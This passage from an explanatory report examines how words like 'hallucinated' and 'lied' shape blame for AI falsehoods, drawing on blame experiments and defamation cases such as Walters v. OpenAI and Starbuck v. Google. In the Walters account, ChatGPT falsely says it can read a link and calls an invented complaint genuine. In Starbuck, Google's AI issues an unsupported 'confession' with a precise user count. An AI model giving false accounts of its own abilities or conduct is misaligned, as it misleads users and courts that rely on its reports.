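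Joo's studies are good evidence that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. Whether they blame the company less depends on how researchers ask the question. Joo urges caution here and notes that the company received more blame than the AI even when the AI had a name and hobbies. The results for Tony are also weak evidence about the effect of "hallucinated", a single word that most readers have seen many times.

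### The study of 815 readers: seven pages of human-like language

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the largest of these experiments and used the most ordinary language. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems (programs that suggest films or products) into two versions each, one human-like and one plain. The human-like version states that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them". The plain articles on recommendation systems also named companies as the users of the technology, which is close to what Brookings proposes.

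Each American participant read one version, seven or eight pages long, and took a reading test. Of the 815 who passed, 718 had read one of these packets. The other 97 had read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks from AI, which Hou and colleagues included to check that a single session could change anyone's mind.

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most (1) to least (3) responsible in six short cases of harm. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave a wrong answer about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction.

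Wording made almost no difference. Among people who read about language models, the developer's average rank went from 2.06 to 2.09 after the human-like version and from 1.97 to 2.01 after the plain one. Across both technologies, Hou and colleagues found that the results for the developer were 6.4 times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 6.7 for the user and 7.3 for the AI, and values above 3 usually count as moderate evidence. The researchers also asked about matters such as job losses, safety testing and loss of control. Twelve of the thirteen outcomes favored no effect, and the remaining one was inconclusive.

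A null result is convincing only if the test could have detected an effect. Reading the Doomsday packet once strongly changed people's opinions on AI's impact on society and on whether safety testing works, but it didn't change how they ranked the user or the developer. Either people hold firm views about responsibility, or ranking three parties is too crude to detect a small change. Someone who began to blame the developer somewhat less, but still more than the AI, would give the same ranking as before.

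Hou and colleagues also varied the wording only in the background reading, and everyone judged the same cases of harm. They therefore tested whether human-like language affects later judgments, whereas Petersen and Almor changed the description of the harm itself. A headline about Dr. Holt is closer to what Petersen and Almor tested. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that years of exposure have an effect that one session does not.

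Apart from any effect of wording, participants on average ranked the user as the most responsible party, ahead of the developer and the AI. Some of the cases made this ranking more likely, including one in which the user deliberately spread misinformation. Still, a claimant may be wrong to expect the public to blame the developer first.

### What mock jurors do with the machine's share of the blame

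If people do blame the machine, their blame must either disappear or go to someone else in a lawsuit, because the machine can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an experiment with 199 American adults acting as jurors to study where the blame goes. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had to pass a lesson on legal fault first. Each judged two of four invented cases, in three phases.

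One case concerned an author who emailed an unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system and asked for feedback. The company behind the system used the upload as training data, other users later extracted long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how percentages of fault become money and divided the fault a final time while a calculator displayed the results.

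Three participants gave the same answer in the first phase, with 10 percent for the author, 40 for the company, 35 for the editor and 15 for the AI. They then differed in how they treated the AI's 15 percent.

| Second-phase answer | Author | Company | Editor | Combined increase for author and editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points |
| Participant 099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points |
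| Participant 033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points |

Participant 167 moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant 033 raised the author's and the editor's shares and lowered the company's. Under rules that reduce victims' damages by their own share of the blame and make each defendant pay only its own share, the author would recover at most $75,000 on Participant 033's figures and $90,000 on Participant 167's. If the editor had no money, the author would collect $30,000 instead of $55,000.

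Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. This produced 97 judgments, each by one person about one case. In 71 of them (73 percent), some of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim, the user or both.

That figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's share of the blame. Participant 099 counts as a case of leakage but only enlarged the three remaining shares in proportion, from 10, 40 and 35 to 12, 47 and 41. American courts often divide the share of a defendant who can't pay in the same way. When the researchers counted only records in which the victim or the user received more than this proportional share, the number fell to 26 out of 95, or 27 percent. Those 26 are about 7 percent of all the judgments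 in the study.

The lower figure is the better estimate of how often people actively moved blame onto the victim or user. Even that may be too high, because some people may have changed their minds anyway, and no comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list. The higher figure matters to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

The study can't show that human-like words cause any of this, because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording. Participants read the same description of each case in all three phases. Some descriptions did use human-like words, such as one in which an AI system "assumed" that old business records were irrelevant and deleted them without asking. One participant gave that system 65 percent of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Critics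 fear this outcome, but it occurred even though the description named the company as the developer and deployer and listed it as a defendant.

People who blamed the AI more also did not tend to see more of a mind in AI systems. Blame had a correlation of only 0.12 with believing that AI systems can plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with believing that they can feel pain and pleasure. Neither was clearly different from zero. This seems to conflict with Joo's results, but Joo asked about the particular AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that participants use in daily life. Some participants blamed the AI simply because it had done the damage, and others gave it less of the blame because they thought its behavior depended on the company. People can evidently blame a machine without believing that it has a mind, so removing words about minds may not stop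 them from blaming it.

Dr. Holt would be in a better position than the author. In each of the four cases, the victim had done something a juror could criticize, such as sending a novel as an ordinary file after the publisher had recommended view-only links. Dr. Holt did nothing, and the patient only asked the chatbot a question, so jurors would have less reason to shift the AI's share of the blame to either of them.

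For cases in which the user gets a share of the blame, Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the victim collect the full sum due from any one careless company or user. This would protect a victim when the user has no money, but not when jurors have moved the blame to the victim. In the third phase, learning how the money would be divided rarely led participants to change their percentages enough to alter who had to pay, which suggests that jurors would not abuse such a rule.

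### An experiment on the four words

None of these studies compares "hallucinated", "confabulated", "lied" and "bullshitted", though such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Hou and colleagues found few controlled experiments on how language affects people's views of AI.

Every participant would read a short news story making clear that the medical board had never suspended Dr. Holt. The versions would differ only in whether the chatbot "falsely stated", "hallucinated", "confabulated", "lied" or "bullshitted" that the board had suspended Dr. Holt for fraud. Because the chatbot would be the subject every time, the experiment would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the grammar, which the "Dr. AI" study could not do.

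Half of the stories would also name the developer and the website's owner, while the other half would mention only "a chatbot". The versions that name the companies should add no information about what they did. A sentence such as "the developer never tested it for false accusations" would give readers a reason to blame the developer, so any increase in blame could come from that evidence of carelessness rather than from naming the companies.

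Participants would first rate the blame of the developer, the website's owner, the user, Dr. Holt and the AI separately from 0 to 100. They would then divide 100 percent of the fault, once with the AI and once without it. The order matters because Joo's results changed with the method. Participants would also say how much each company should pay, since blame and payment can differ. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

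The experiment would need about 2,800 people, with 560 reading each of the four verbs and 560 reading the neutral version. That would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between a given verb and the neutral version, after correcting for four comparisons. Judging by the spread of ratings in the "Dr. AI" study, that difference is about 4.6 points out of 100 in ratings of the company's responsibility. The researchers should repeat the experiment with other false outputs, in case something about Dr. Holt's story produced the result, and check that readers know what "confabulated" means.

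If readers of "hallucinated" rated the developer as clearly less responsible than readers of "falsely stated" did, the critics would be right about that word. If "lied" raised the AI's rating but left the developer's unchanged, the word would not put responsibility on the developers, as Dan York hoped it would. If naming the two companies made more difference than any of the verbs, editors could worry less about "hallucinated" and more about stories that don't say who made the chatbot.

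## American libel cases: does it matter whether the machine lied or hallucinated?

A newspaper that knowingly prints a falsehood about an American public figure can lose a libel case, while one that makes an honest mistake will usually win. The difference between "lied" and "hallucinated" therefore seems most likely to decide who pays in libel cases. Claimants have described false outputs as lies, and companies have described them as errors or hallucinations. In the two main rulings so far, from Georgia and Delaware, the judges focused much more on what people at the companies knew and how much the claimants had to prove at that stage than on these labels.

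### Whose knowledge counts

A public figure who sues an organization for libel must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, meaning they knew the statement was false or probably false. The US Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). At a newspaper, those people are reporters and editors, but nobody at a chatbot company writes the chatbot's answers.

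OpenAI relied on this gap when the radio host Mark Walters sued it over a false output. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argues that no employee drafted or reviewed the output or knew about it beforehand, and that people could not feasibly check every answer. A footnote adds that Walters was "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice because the statements were "a computer output". Walters replied in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that OpenAI was claiming immunity for "a machine that creates lies without human intervention".

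Walters had a point, because a rule designed for newspapers gives a company more protection the less its staff have to do with what it publishes. But calling the model's false statements "lies" doesn't solve this problem, because even if tests show that the model had the right answer available, the claimant still has no evidence about anyone at OpenAI.

Private claimants such as Dr. Holt usually need to prove only negligence. In a Georgia libel case, this means showing that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher in its position would have. The claimant normally needs an expert to explain what reasonable care would involve.

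### How ChatGPT accused Mark Walters

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated programs about gun rights and calls himself the loudest voice in America on the subject. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, quotes a description of his lawsuit as the first against an AI developer over a "hallucinated" accusation.

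On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Fred Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. He pasted sections of it into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and entered only the complaint's web address.

ChatGPT first replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the address again, it produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On the next attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, who had never held the post. It also produced what purported to be the complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that doesn't exist.

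Riehl searched for news of the case and found none, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head, who told him that the accusation was invented. This took Riehl about 90 minutes, and he published nothing. The next day, he and Walters each entered exactly the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. An error that does not recur is hard to catch by ordinary testing, which helps a developer accused of negligence.

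The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" and found parts of the output nonsensical. Walters quoted the same testimony to show that Riehl had found the statements "very convincing" and had begun to suspect Walters of wrongdoing. Riehl had also asked his business partner, who agreed that the accusation could be true. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit in files that weren't public. The accounts are compatible, because Riehl knew immediately that the summary didn't match the document but wondered for a while whether it described a real case.

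### Three reasons why Walters lost

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case before trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for Walters. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that Cason gave three independent reasons, each enough to defeat his claim.

First, Cason held that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as stating actual facts. Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, before the lawsuit began. He had also seen it produce fiction before. OpenAI warned users in a notice under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and advised them in its terms of use to check the output.

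Cason reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it" (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). This is the weakest step in the ruling, because people try to verify an accusation when they think it may be true, and a careful journalist would check even a reliable source's tip. The ruling is more persuasive on the facts of the case, since Riehl had the real complaint and knew the foundation's officers.

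The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every damaging error however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce false outputs were "industry-leading", and Walters called no expert to contradict this.

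Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had an argument against that. A person can become a public figure for a particular controversy by joining it, but there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT produced one. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy work of gun-rights groups, in which Walters was prominent. If courts accept such broad definitions, people who campaign on any public issue may have to prove actual malice even when a chatbot accuses them of an invented crime.

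Finally, Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm. He had told friends that the lawsuit brought him "massive" media attention. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Walters replied that asking would have been pointless, since OpenAI can't retract a statement from a finished chat. That is true of the chat, but by asking, he would have informed OpenAI's staff of the accusation, and he had no other evidence that they knew of it.

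### Why knowing about errors was not enough

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings were an admission that it knew its product "randomly spits out lies of every kind imaginable". The company constantly reminded users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true.

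Cason rejected the argument because OpenAI's knowledge was too general. AEI reports that she required evidence that someone at the company could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false.

If a developer knows only that 10 percent of its chatbot's factual answers are false, then as far as it knows, the next one is 90 percent likely to be true. The developer is therefore not highly aware that the next answer is probably false.

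But the error rate depends on the request. When a model that can't open web pages summarizes one from its address alone, it invents almost every detail it adds. Simon Willison had publicly described this fault in ChatGPT a month before Riehl's chat. If Walters had shown that OpenAI's staff knew how often ChatGPT invented the contents of links, he could have argued that they knew a narrow class of answers, including this one, were probably false. That would have been a better argument than one about a general tendency to lie. Cason might still have rejected it because she wanted evidence about the specific output, and OpenAI could have pointed out that ChatGPT had initially declined to read the link.

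Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Clay Calvert, who wrote the AEI article, welcomes it because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. Calvert thinks a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's accusation should be easier to sue than the company that made the chatbot. That works when a newspaper has repeated the accusation, but if patients read it in the chatbot's answer and go elsewhere, Dr. Holt has no newspaper to sue. Dr. Holt also never saw the warning that protects the company.

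Goldman, a law professor, thinks the lawsuit is too weak to offer more than limited guidance. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, no plaintiff will win this kind of case. Goldman also worries about judging OpenAI by industry standards, because a company of its size largely sets them and smaller developers may be unable to meet them.

### Starbuck, Meta and the value of a complaint

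Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, had something that Walters lacked. He had complained before he sued.

Starbuck first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he alleged that he had repeatedly told Meta about this and other fabrications and that it failed to correct them. The parties settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire Starbuck as a consultant on political bias in its AI. A settlement sets no precedent, but Quinn Emanuel thinks the case shows that a complaint can give a claimant leverage.

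Libel law normally judges fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint about an article already in print doesn't show what the newspaper's editors knew when they published it. But a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. If it repeats an accusation after the company has received a complaint, the repetition is a new publication, and by then the company's staff may know the accusation is false.

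Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had made a similar argument in *Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 article on liability for AI output. He suggested that a company could be acting with actual malice if someone told it about a specific false statement and it did not take reasonable steps to block that statement. This is the most practical answer to OpenAI's point that nobody writes the outputs, because the claimant can then point to an employee who read the complaint and could have acted on it, instead of an author.

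### Twenty-two accusations against Starbuck

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. In his complaint, he accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" that portrayed him as a monster, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Her opinion sets out the facts as Starbuck alleges them, because a judge must assume they are true at this stage.

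Starbuck first complained in December 2023. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, produced arguments for executing him. He posted about this on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck posted again that month. Google's legal department received two written complaints from him, on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

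The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Several accused Starbuck of sexual assault, including the rape of a minor. Four said he was at the January 6 riot. Others said he had an abused ex-wife, who doesn't exist, that he had a criminal record, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of this is true. Claims Journal says the suit is about Bard's earlier statements, but the opinion treats those only as part of the evidence that Google knew it had a problem.

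The dates help Starbuck, because every output came after both letters. But the first five outputs appeared only two days after the second letter, and Google could say that was too soon for a repair. That excuse is weaker for the last output, which appeared 66 days after the second letter. The content of the letters, which neither side gave the court, may matter more. Someone at Google who read a letter about a false assault accusation would not know from it that the company's AI would later invent a shooting.

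Google attributes such outputs to hallucination. Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to its chief executive after Gemma, one of Google's models, produced a false story that Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. By her account, a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. Google later told her that they were unavoidable in all large language models. Blackburn rejected this explanation and blamed "a catastrophic failure of oversight".

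The dispute with Blackburn was partly about a word, but whichever word is used, she had notified Google's chief executive of a particular false accusation in her letters. The letters came too late to show what Google knew when the 22 outputs appeared, but they would be relevant to what it knew if its products repeated the story.

### A chatbot's confession as evidence

Starbuck's most unusual evidence came from Google's AI. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage the reputations of people Google's executives disagreed with politically. It also reported that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

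Google replied that Starbuck had obtained the admission of bias through manipulative prompts, which would make the admission another hallucination. It also pointed out that his complaint portrays the AI as constantly inventing things about him, yet relies on what the AI generated about itself.

Adams would not reject either admission at this stage, because a complaint in Delaware has to meet only a "minimal" standard, under which success must be conceivable rather than likely. She considered it possible that Google's AI tracked its users, counted them correctly and reported the number without manipulation by Starbuck. The number helped Starbuck show publication, because Adams could infer from it that other people had received the 22 outputs. She also considered it possible that the AI could examine its own design and had accurately reported a bias that Google's staff had built into it. She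 called this theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other.

That falls far short of finding the admissions reliable, and there are good reasons to doubt them. A language model generates a plausible reply to its prompt, and a confession is a plausible reply to a user who keeps accusing it of bias. Reuters could not learn what xAI had decided from the apology that Grok generated on request in January 2026. A model can generate a figure such as 2,843,917 as easily as a round number, so the figure's precision is not evidence that it came from a database. The chatbot could not have looked the number up unless Google had connected it to the company's usage records.

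Two exchanges in the Walters case show how unreliable such reports can be. When Riehl asked ChatGPT whether it could read the link, it falsely answered yes. When he later challenged it about the invented complaint, it replied that the document appeared to be genuine. If Starbuck can use a chatbot's confession as evidence against a company, a company could use a chatbot's denial in its defense. Neither should count for much without supporting records.

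Calvert (2026) asks in the subtitle of *Defamation by AI Hallucination* what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". A human informer is useful because they saw or heard what happened. Whether Google's AI had any information about what the company's executives intended is a factual question. Google's design documents and internal messages would be much better evidence of those intentions than the chatbot's statements.

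### Other evidence of malice

Adams also relied on the complaints Starbuck had sent. Google argued that his letters went to its lawyers, not the engineers responsible for the AI. She replied that the legal department might include people responsible for policing the outputs, since managing such a product is a team effort. If other courts agree, a company could not claim ignorance by keeping complaints away from its engineers. Starbuck would still have to prove who read the letters and what they could have done.

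She was less careful with the allegation that Google's AI had invented sources for its claims. Courts treat invented sources as evidence of actual malice because a reporter who makes up a source knows it doesn't exist. But a language model can generate a false citation without anyone at the company knowing. The allegation may help show that Google's product was badly designed, but without more evidence it doesn't show what anyone at Google believed.

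Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question. Her opinion establishes only that Starbuck may look for evidence.

### How the two rulings compare

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, and Adams answered that it came from a different stage of a different kind of case.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
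| Stage | Summary judgment, after discovery | Motion to dismiss, before discovery |
| What the claimant needed | Evidence that could support a verdict | Allegations that could conceivably succeed |
| Notice to the company | None before the lawsuit | Posts from December 2023 and two letters in 2025 |
| Disclaimers | In evidence, and important to the result | Not in the complaint, so left for later |
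| Theory of intent | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invented things | Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame Starbuck |
| The reader's belief | Riehl doubted the output and soon disproved it | Delaware does not require proof that readers believed it |
| Harm | Walters admitted that there was none | Starbuck alleges emotional distress |
| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues |

The cases came out differently mostly because they were decided at different stages. Walters had survived a motion to dismiss too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported in January 2024 that Cason had denied OpenAI's motion without a detailed explanation. She ruled for OpenAI 16 months later, once the evidence was in. Starbuck could easily lose at that stage too. He has agreed for now that he is a public figure, so he will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of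 actual malice.

The courts' treatment of disclaimers also depended on the stage of each case. Google argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. Adams refused to accept this because she didn't know what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters*, OpenAI had answered all those questions about one reader. Google would have to answer them for a much larger audience, some of whom may have had no reason to doubt the outputs. Two people approached Starbuck in 2025 about what they had read, and one "expressed belief" that he had been at the January 6 riot.

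Adams also noted a problem not raised in Walters. A disclaimer telling users that a company's product makes mistakes would itself be misleading if the company had intended the falsehood, and Google cited no case on how a court should treat such a disclaimer. The difference between an error and a lie could have legal consequences here, but only if Starbuck proves that people at Google intended the outputs.

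### Wolf River Electric and the easier test

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a better chance than either man. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, blaming the AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results.

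If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will only have to prove negligence. The summary's readers were also ordinary customers who had no copy of a real complaint to compare it with, and its links to sources made it look reliable. An American court may still decide that they should have been skeptical, though Connor reported that a Munich court has rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly.

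Wolf River can also suggest a specific precaution, which Walters did not. It alleges that the pages cited in the AI Overview did not support the accusation. An expert could testify about whether Google could have checked those pages for any mention of a lawsuit before displaying the summary, how often such a check would fail, and what it would cost. Such testimony would answer Cason's objection that Walters was asking for strict liability, because Google could avoid blame by taking the precaution. The research by Kalai and colleagues could also help, since it shows that developers can train models to withhold uncertain answers.

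Wolf River may find damages harder to prove. Quinn Emanuel reports that the company has documented canceled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars but claims between $110 million and $210 million. If the court decides that the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, Wolf River could not recover presumed damages without proving actual malice. Otherwise, it would have to prove the rest of its losses.

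A federal court returned the case to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026, and it was still in pretrial when Quinn Emanuel described it. No American court has yet decided after a trial whether a developer was negligent in letting its AI defame a private claimant.

In an earlier case, Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, by joining statements about each man with the word "however". In October 2024 a judge sent the dispute to arbitration, which is private and may produce no published decision. None of the four words describes the error well, because the statements were true and only the suggestion that they were about the same man was false.

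### What the words did in court

Neither judge gave "lie" or "hallucination" a legal meaning, and both used the language of the dispute they were hearing. Cason wrote about OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination. Adams, describing Starbuck's complaints, wrote that Google's AI agents "had lied about him". If both had written "produced false outputs", Cason would still have wanted evidence about people at OpenAI, and Adams would still have allowed Starbuck to look for such evidence at Google.

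Early in the Walters case, OpenAI used a word other than the four this report covers. It suggested that its outputs were "probabilistic" and so could never really be statements of fact, according to *Walters v. OpenAI* by Knowing Machines, a research project on AI. If a court accepted that, no chatbot's output could be libelous. Walters's lawyers called the word a euphemism in their response, which The Volokh Conspiracy published. OpenAI lost its motion to dismiss. It eventually won the case, but Judge Cason relied on what Riehl, the ChatGPT user, knew and the warnings he had seen, which would not protect a developer in every case.

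The word "hallucination" could help defendants more through its effect on readers. Quinn Emanuel raises the possibility that as the public becomes more aware of hallucinations, it will become less reasonable to take a chatbot's statements as fact. The word has spread that awareness more than any legal notice has, and OpenAI's on-screen warning to Riehl didn't even use it. As the word becomes more familiar, a company can more easily argue that a reasonable reader would have doubted the accusation.

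Courts should be wary of that argument. Cason held that OpenAI's general knowledge of ChatGPT's errors did not amount to knowledge that the output at issue was false, and readers are in the same position. A patient who has heard that chatbots hallucinate cannot tell that the sentence about Dr. Holt is false, and may decide that it is safer to find another doctor. The legal questions differ, since one concerns what a company's staff actually knew and the other how a reasonable reader would understand a statement. But a court that considers general awareness too vague to make a company responsible should not assume that it is enough to protect the person falsely accused.

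Starbuck's phrase "deliberate, engineered" has had more effect so far than "radioactive lies" because it is an allegation about what people at Google did, which discovery can test. Google will have records of who read the two letters, which accusations the letters listed, and whether anyone tried to block those accusations. If an engineer read about the false assault accusation and chose to do nothing about it, Starbuck could have a case for actual malice even if everyone in court called the output a hallucination.

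## Courts that ask whose statement it is

Starbuck will eventually need evidence of what people at Google knew. Courts in Canada and Germany have instead started by asking whether a false output counts as the company's own statement. If it does, a claimant can win without showing that anyone at the company knew about it. Under one German rule, the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless either.

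### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and apply for the lower fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the answer linked to an airline page that contradicted it. Moffatt claimed $880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

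Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That well-known phrase is his summary of an argument the airline never explained. He found the argument "remarkable" and replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

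Because Moffatt was claiming money for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers also had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it was negligent, and that Moffatt relied on the false statement and lost money as a result, according to the law firm Lerners. Rivers found all of this in February 2024 and awarded $650.88, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. An airline can test its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, so carelessness is easier to prove in such a case than when a model invents a stranger's disciplinary record.

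The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), who reported it to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem superficially. In reply, Low (2024) identified the passage about the separate legal entity as one of two that mattered.

### Two publishers and another company's scam

A Munich court has since examined the question in much more detail. On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and included a claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, a description of subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advice on what to do about them. The overview for another search six days later added an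 allegation of invoices for phone calls that had never taken place. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a formal complaint on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 the overview was still much the same. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

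The publishers applied for an interim injunction, a provisional order a court can make before a full trial. The regional court granted most of their request on May 28, in LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26. It relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets people demand an end to an interference with their rights. German courts apply this section to reputation as well as property, and companies can use it too. The claimant does not have to prove fault.

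The judges next had to decide whether Google had caused the interference directly or had only contributed to someone else's. For a search engine, this depends on whether it merely helps users find other people's pages or adopts the content as its own. The judges assess this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user.

They gave two reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. First, the overviews answered the question, evaluated the material and arranged it under headings that appeared in none of the sources, which went beyond listing results. Second, and more importantly, the overviews contained claims that the sources did not make. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies.

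The judges attributed these statements to Google because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because it alone could influence the AI's algorithms. They did not ask whether any employee had seen the accusation or whether the AI believed it.

### Why the rules for search engines did not protect Google

Google relied on a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about ordinary search results. The court held that people need search engines to use the internet, and that an operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot be expected to check every page in advance. An operator therefore has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation.

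The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can check an overview against the pages it is based on, without contacting anyone. People also don't need overviews to find their way around the internet, because they can use the list of links. Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

The 2013 autocomplete ruling was a closer precedent. In that case, the same federal court held Google responsible for suggested search terms once the company knew of the problem. But autocomplete suggests what to search for, while the publishers were complaining about an answer, a complete statement that Google's AI had composed from several pages.

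Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. German press law already holds a newspaper responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even though a careful reader could turn to the full article inside. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to open every link before believing it.

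Judge Cason reasoned almost the opposite way in Walters's case, where the user's ability to check the output helped OpenAI. The rulings differ partly because Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and had seen several warnings. But Cason also asked how one particular reader understood the output, while the Munich judges asked how the average user would.

The judgment is less strict than the headlines about it suggest. The judges were willing to consider a rule under which Google must check an overview only after someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected a duty limited to obvious violations, which would have left the publishers with nobody to sue over a less obvious falsehood, because the linked pages did not contain the claim. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker,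 suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may affect search companies more than the finding that the overviews are their own statements.

### The missing word and the missing conviction

The judges in the Munich case wrote about untrue factual claims and unlawful opinions. Their judgment does not use the words "hallucination", "confabulation", "lying" or "bullshit". Adding "hallucination" would have made no difference, because section 1004 concerns who caused an interference, not what kind of mistake it was.

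The machine's lack of a mind counted against Google on one point. The judges classed the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a value judgment. German law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones, and Google could in principle claim that protection. But the judges gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. They added that the opinion rested on a false claim of a link with the other companies.

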